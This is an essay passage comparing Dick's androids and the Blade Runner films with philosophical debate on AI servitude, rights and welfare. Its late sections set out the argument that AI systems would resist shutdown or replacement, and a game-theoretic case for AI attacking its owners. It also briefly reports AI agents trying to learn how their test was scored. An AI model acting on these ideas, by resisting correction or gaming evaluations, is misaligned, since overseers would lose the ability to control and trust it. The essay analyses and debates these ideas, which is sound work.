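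Baty's drug experiments support Sims's view that exclusion was the motive. But exclusion can't explain why the androids chose Earth, where they still can't take part in Mercerism and the police shoot them. Sims also argues that people withhold empathy from androids because empathy would make owning them morally awkward. If so, the definition of humanity is partly an excuse for keeping slaves, which makes Sims's reading closer to Street's than it first appears.

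Dick's own recollection, which Street quotes from a 1996 book by Paul Sammon, was different again. Dick says that in 1966 he thought "android personalities" were so lethal that people might have to fight them. He feared that we would "become like the androids in our very effort to wipe them out". Street connects the remark with the Vietnam War, which preoccupied Dick at the time.

This fear appears often in the novel. Isidore imagines a bounty hunter as a thing with no emotions or face that is replaced by an identical one if it is killed (chapter 14). Deckard, sick of the work after Luft's death, says the police should use androids for it (chapter 12). When Baty cries out for his wife in chapter 19, Deckard says, "Okay, you loved her," and shoots him.

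Dick doesn't mention labor in his recollection, so it doesn't directly support Street's reading. But it doesn't rule that reading out, because a person can be both enslaved and dangerous. Slaveholders feared the people they owned, and treated that fear as a reason to control them more harshly.

### The short life

Androids in the novel live only a few years because of an engineering failure. Rachael says they "wear out like ants" (chapter 16). In chapter 17, she says she has existed for two years and asks how long she has left. Deckard answers that she has about two more, and she remarks that the makers could never solve the problem of cell replacement.

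Street gives two other reasons, but cites no passage for either: the Rosens keep androids short-lived to sell more of them, and to stop them from learning enough to resist. *From Fake Cop to Real Blade Runner* (Gibson, 2021), which compares the novel with both films, also says that the lifespans in the novel are "pre-programmed". The idea of a deliberate limit probably comes from the first film. A company might well want a product that wears out, and Rachael is not a reliable witness, but she has no obvious reason to lie about this, and no one in the novel contradicts her.

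### *Blade Runner* (1982)

Ridley Scott's film moves the story to Los Angeles and calls the androids replicants. Its opening text says that they were used as "slave labor" on other planets and that Earth outlawed them after a bloody mutiny. The novel gives no such history for the ban. The text also says of police shooting replicants, "This was not called execution. It was called retirement."

In the film, Deckard's police chief explains that the designers expected replicants to develop emotions after a few years and gave them a four-year lifespan so that they would die before those feelings caused trouble. This reverses the novel's excuse for owning androids, which is that they supposedly can't feel for others.

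Blade Runner also gives the leader, whose name is now spelled Roy Batty, a different reason to come to Earth. He wants Eldon Tyrell, the head of the company that made him, to extend his life. Tyrell says it can't be done, and Batty kills him. No android in the novel confronts the Rosens or asks them for anything.

Gibson sees this as a development from the novel, whose androids supposedly want only to survive from one moment to the next and have no art, music or hobbies. That is wrong about Luft, who sings Mozart and spends one of her last free hours at an exhibition, and about Baty, who has a theory of why android life is sacred. The film adds a replicant who says openly what has been done to him. While Deckard hangs from a roof, Batty remarks that it is quite an experience to live in fear, and adds, "That's what it is to be a slave."

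Batty then pulls Deckard to safety, although Deckard has killed two of his friends, and so shows the pity that Dick's androids are supposed to lack. But Batty has also killed J. F. Sebastian, the lonely designer who took him in, so he isn't simply a better person than the novel's Baty. The film makes it much harder to deny that replicants have moral status, while the novel challenges readers to sympathize with androids who may have been wronged and are often cruel.

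### *Blade Runner 2049* (2017)

In Denis Villeneuve's sequel, the industrialist Niander Wallace has bought what was left of Tyrell's company and makes replicants that obey. According to Gibson, Wallace is trying to solve the problem that a more capable android does better work but is harder to control. In the short film *2036: Nexus Dawn*, Wallace demonstrates his replicants' obedience by telling one to choose between its own life and his, and it cuts its own throat.

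The main character, K, is one of these obedient replicants. He hunts older models for the Los Angeles police, doing the killing that Deckard suggested androids should do. At the start of the film, K kills Sapper Morton, an escaped replicant who runs his own farm. When Morton asks K how it feels to kill his own kind, K replies that he doesn't kill his own kind, because they don't run.

K has a salary, an apartment and the chance of a bonus. Gibson argues that "a paid slave is still a slave", because K's commander can have him killed and he can't refuse her orders. After an assignment he has to take a "baseline" test, repeating lines from Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire* while a machine checks whether the work has disturbed him. K is in danger if he feels too much, whereas androids fail the Voigt-Kampff test by feeling too little.

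Gibson goes too far in saying that K is physically unable to refuse an order. K's commander tells him to find and kill the replicant Rachael's child, and he falsely reports that he has done it. Either Wallace's method doesn't work as well as he claims, or it prevents open refusal but not lying.

Wallace wants the child because he can't manufacture replicants fast enough and hopes to breed them. He says that "Every leap of civilization was built off the back of a disposable workforce", and that people lost their stomach for slaves unless the slaves were engineered. Eldon Rosen, in the novel, says only that he gave customers what they wanted, while Wallace admits he means slavery and defends it by its results. But even if forced labor helped build past civilizations, that doesn't show that they needed it, and it gives the workers no reason to accept it. Under his plan, replicants would also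 be born into servitude, as people were under American slavery but androids in the novel are not, since they can't have children.

In Blade Runner 2049, Freysa, the leader of a group of escaped replicants, tells K that if a replicant can have a baby, replicants are their own masters. She says she is building an army to free the rest. The novel never quite shows an organized revolt like this. Freysa also asks K to kill Deckard, because Wallace has captured him and he might lead Wallace to the group, but K rescues him instead.

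## The novel's question in debates about AI servants

Philosophers and computer scientists now argue about whether an artificial worker could have a real claim to freedom, as Freysa believes. Some cite Dick's novel or *Blade Runner*, usually as an illustration.

### Who cites Dick

Kanta Dihal's *Enslaved Minds* (2020), a chapter in the essay collection *AI Narratives*, comes closest to the novel's subject. It compares fictional robot uprisings with the history of slave revolts. Dihal says that giving machines minds raises ethical questions that giving them muscle power does not, and that intelligent machines might be as justified in breaking free as human slaves were. Her case studies include the 1982 film, in which Batty talks openly about being a slave, but not Dick's novel. The others are Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels.

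In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Garza cite both the novel and the film, and use Dick's androids to ask whether someone could lack full moral status because of something about how they were made that neither they nor their friends can detect. They say that people in that fictional world see androids as having "lesser rights", which is too mild, since no one in the novel mentions an android having any. Their later chapter, *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), cites the novel and both films in a note as an example of biological beings that a culture regards as AI.

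In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) lists *Blade Runner* among films about what it takes for a robot to be a moral agent. She uses it to illustrate what she considers a mistake, that many science fiction fans are comfortable concluding they owe something to anything that perceives, communicates and remembers.

Burton (2018), in *How Philip K. Dick redefined what it means to be (in)human*, credits the novel with "immense lasting influence", but focuses mainly on how it challenges an ideal of humanity as white, male and rational. The novel's influence on AI ethics is harder to establish. Stories about artificial slaves are much older than Dick (*AI Narratives* has a chapter on those of the Renaissance), so a philosopher who worries about enslaving robots may have got the idea elsewhere.

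### Why owning an artificial person would wrong it

Schwitzgebel and Garza defend AI rights with what they call the No-Relevant-Difference Argument:

1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them that explains why.
2. There could be AIs that do not differ from human beings in any relevant way.
3. There could therefore be AIs that deserve about as much consideration as human beings.

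They count only psychological and social differences as relevant. To show that being artificial doesn't matter in itself, they imagine replacing a damaged part of a woman's brain with an artificial part that does the same job. She keeps her rights. Surgeons could repeat the operation until nothing natural was left, and she wouldn't seem to lose her rights at any point. The example depends on her consciousness not fading along the way, which a critic could dispute.

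On this view, a bone marrow test can't justify killing an android. An empathy test at least measures something psychological, but Deckard would still have to explain why empathy should decide who may live.

Another objection is that AI lives matter less because AIs can be copied. In chapter 16, Rachael learns that Pris is the same model as she is, so Dick's androids are copies in a sense. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that copying could make a difference. They think that if a being split into five and one of the five died ten minutes later, the death would be less tragic than that of someone unique. But Rachael and Pris share only a design and have led separate lives, and Rachael's survival does nothing for Pris.

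Moral status alone doesn't make ownership wrong. Most people think a dog's interests matter for the dog's own sake, and they still buy dogs. The case against owning an artificial worker needs the stronger premise that the worker has the kind of mind that entitles humans to run their own lives. An owner who can sell that worker or choose all its tasks denies it this right, however kindly they treat it.

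An owner might answer that the worker should be grateful to exist, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think its makers would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their own child. On their view, Eldon Rosen, who poses as Rachael's uncle, would have real obligations to her.

### Bryson's rule for builders

Bryson would prevent the problem by not building such beings. Despite her title, she says robots should be owned as servants, not as people. She wants builders to make robots that nobody owes anything to. A robot's memory should be continuously backed up elsewhere, its body should be mass-produced, and builders should avoid a human shape where they can. Nobody should ever have to hesitate between saving a person and saving a robot from a fire. A robot may need to report that someone is damaging it, but she sees no reason to make it suffer to do so.

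The Rosen Association does nearly the opposite. It makes its androids more human with each model, and no one can restore a dead one. In *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), Bryson says the beings in *Blade Runner* are really "modified clones" and that owning them would be unethical. She also says she has stopped using the line "robots should be slaves" in talks because she realized that nobody can use the word "slave" without invoking its human history.

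Bryson argues that because people should not own moral subjects but will own whatever they manufacture, they should not manufacture moral subjects. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, she states this conclusion as a duty "not to build AI we are obliged to".

The weakest step in Bryson's argument is her claim that people will own whatever they manufacture. She calls this a political and economic reality, but laws can change, and fertility clinics already help to make people without owning them. Her rule also depends on builders knowing when they are about to make a moral subject. In *The Full Rights Dilemma*, Schwitzgebel (2023) thinks builders may soon make AI whose personhood is debatable. People who treat it as a person may sacrifice human interests for something with no interests worth the sacrifice, while people who don't may do it a terrible wrong. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) give the example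 of letting five people die in a fire to save six robots that turn out to feel nothing. They recommend not creating AI of unclear status, which is stricter than Bryson's rule, and they admit that this might rule out a lot.

### Workers who want their work

The advertisement in chapter 2 promises colonists a loyal android, but Dick never shows one who is happy to serve. In *Blade Runner 2049*, the replicant K mostly obeys without seeming to enjoy it. If a company could make a worker that loved its work, the objection that servitude makes androids miserable would no longer apply.

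The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks making such a worker could be permissible. He first defended this view in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007) and developed it four years later in *Designing People to Serve*. He accepts that an artificial person would matter as much as a human. He imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes people to order. One button makes a person with ordinary human desires. Others make someone who dislikes tobacco and loves mathematics, someone whose greatest pleasure is making other people happy, and someone who loves doing laundry.

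Petersen tries to show that there is no good place to draw the line. Evolution might one day produce humans who love mathematics or helping others, he argues, and it wouldn't be wrong to give birth to one. The machine could make a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of such a person. He can't see why the duplicate would be any less free than the original, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to a love of laundry.

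He also asks whom the makers of the laundry worker have wronged. They can't have wronged the worker by not making a sculptor instead, because the sculptor would have been someone else. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. As long as the worker's life is worth living, it is hard to say that its makers harmed it by creating it.

Petersen sets limits. If the worker thinks it over and stops wanting to do laundry, forcing it to continue would be wrong. If people ran out of laundry, they would have to dirty some clothes for it to wash. He also rules out designing people to crave dangerous work. These limits are incompatible with chattel slavery, since a slave owner doesn't have to let a worker quit. Petersen admits that he sometimes still feels there is something "ethically fishy" about the idea.

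Schwitzgebel and Garza reply with the example of Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would burn off his own legs to make his owner smile. They think he fails to see that his life is worth as much as his owner's, and they blame his designers. They propose that any AI with human-level moral status should appreciate its own value. They also say that servants tend to die early because the master gets the place in the bomb shelter. This argument is weaker, since a law could reserve shelter places for servants. Their main objection fits Robo-Jeeves better than it fits Petersen's laundry worker, who can love laundry without feeling inferior to anyone.

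Schwitzgebel and Garza's other proposal, which also applies to the laundry worker, is that an AI able to reflect on its values should have time to explore other values and perhaps change its mind. They support this by comparing two conscious space probes that gladly fly into the sun for science. One wants to do this from its first moment, while the other grows up with robot parents, goes to school and eventually chooses the mission. They think the second probe owns its choice more fully, even if the two end up reasoning and feeling alike.

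### What Petersen and Bales disagree about

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues against Petersen but grants him a great deal. The servants Bales imagines are happy, never have to do anything immoral and can leave whenever they like. They have wanted to serve from the beginning, so nobody has brainwashed them out of earlier desires. Bales still thinks that creating such servants impairs their autonomy, or self-government, for two reasons.

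One reason is that all of such a servant's desires depend on someone else's. It wants to vacuum, for example, only because a human wants a clean room. Bales compares it to a wife described in a 1973 paper by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. The other reason is that the servant's makers gave it those desires for their own benefit.

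Bales says the argument about dependent desires doesn't cover an AI that simply likes laundry. The disagreement about Petersen's laundry worker therefore depends only on whether two people with identical minds can differ in autonomy because of how they came to have those minds. Bales thinks they can, and Petersen disagrees.

In support, Bales borrows a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hardworking graduate student. Beth is more relaxed, until her dean hypnotizes her into having a mind like Ann's. Ann seems autonomous and Beth doesn't, though they now think alike. But the dean took away values Beth already had, and a newly created laundry worker has none to lose. Petersen had already suggested that people confuse designing someone with brainwashing them. Bales also argues that creating someone as a tool is disrespectful in itself. A reader who thinks Petersen's duplicates are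 equally free could agree with that and still deny that the disrespect makes the worker less free.

Bales has a better answer to the nonidentity problem. Suppose a couple have a child just to sell it into slavery. This seems wrong even if the child's life is worth living and the child would otherwise never have existed. So creating someone can be wrong without leaving them worse off. The example doesn't show that creating a willing worker is wrong, since nothing suggests that the child wants to be a slave.

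The two philosophers also imagine different workers. Petersen's might take a break from the laundry for Shakespeare or Mahler, while the ones Bales describes want only to serve. Bales allows that an AI with a wider range of desires, including some it could give up, might serve people to some extent and still be autonomous.

### Revolt without resentment

Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that an AI free to reject human values might be less useful and more dangerous than one whose values stay fixed. Makers would have less reason to fear a willing servant, even though it might be wronged.

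If Deckard is right, Dick's androids revolt because they hate servitude. The usual argument about the danger of advanced AI is instead that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. This argument doesn't depend on the AI feeling resentment or anything else, so it applies even if the AI's owner has always treated it well.

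Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law makes this conflict worse by treating AI systems as the property of the companies that make them. A company that finds an AI shares only forty percent of the company's goals will want to replace it with one that shares eighty percent. A capable AI will expect this and resist, and people will then try harder to shut it down. They think both sides end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

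Some made-up numbers show how this works, and how trade could change it. Each number is what one side gets:

| What the two sides do | Without trade | With trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep the peace | 3 | 8 |
| It attacks and the other side doesn't | 4 | 4 |
| It keeps the peace and the other side attacks | 0 | 0 |
| Both attack | 1 | 1 |

Without trade, attacking is always better because 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. With trade, peace is better as long as the other side also keeps it. But a side that expects an attack should still attack first, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

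Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them, as corporations already can, so that humans and AIs could trade. An AI might, for example, provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. A single contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach no one would be left to sue. A right not to be shut down wouldn't be enough either, because people couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI grew more powerful. No character in the novel suggests giving androids any of these rights.

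One difficulty is that a very powerful AI might not need to trade with people. Salib and Goldstein answer that people could still have something to sell even if AI were better at every task, because an AI would gain by focusing on what it does best and leaving other work to humans. This shows that the AI would do better by trading with people than by ignoring them, but not that it would do better by trading than by taking their land and electricity. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not prevent every catastrophic conflict.

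Bryson's earlier objection that treating robots as persons helps companies avoid responsibility also applies. She compares this to what happens when a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station early on a Sunday, and nobody is there to apologize or call a taxi. If an AI could own money and pay for the harm it did, its maker might try to avoid paying. Lawmakers could keep the maker liable too, but they would have to decide to do so.

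Recent misbehavior by AI agents does not look much like Baty's revolt. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents involved in a break-in seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored.

### AI welfare in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether today's AI could have welfare, meaning that its life could go well or badly for it. In *Should Killer Robots Have Rights?*, the science journalist Horgan (2026) quotes the summary of a talk Schwitzgebel gave that January. Schwitzgebel says that according to some leading theories of consciousness, people are about to create conscious AI, while others imply that nothing like current AI could ever be conscious. Horgan is irritated that philosophers spend time on this instead of real-world problems.

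Some developers have taken the possibility seriously. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a research program on model welfare in April 2025. That August it let two of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they had moral status. Ending a conversation is a much smaller freedom than Bales gives his imaginary servants, who can stop working altogether. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued the same month that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious, which is close to Bryson's position.

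Salib and Goldstein avoid the question of consciousness. They recommend their proposal even to people whose main concern is AI suffering, because it doesn't require settling what an AI feels and because they think politicians would accept it more easily.

Today's AI systems are company property, as Rachael is. But Dick's androids have living bodies, something close to a human brain and one short life each, while a chatbot is software that a company can copy, pause and restart. On Schwitzgebel and Garza's view, lacking a body doesn't by itself deprive a chatbot of moral status. But Luft's nearly human brain is a reason to think that her scream expresses pain, and there is no such reason to think that a chatbot trained on human writing is in pain when it complains. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful, so if one ever came to have moral status, it might be more like Petersen's laundry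 worker than Roy Baty.
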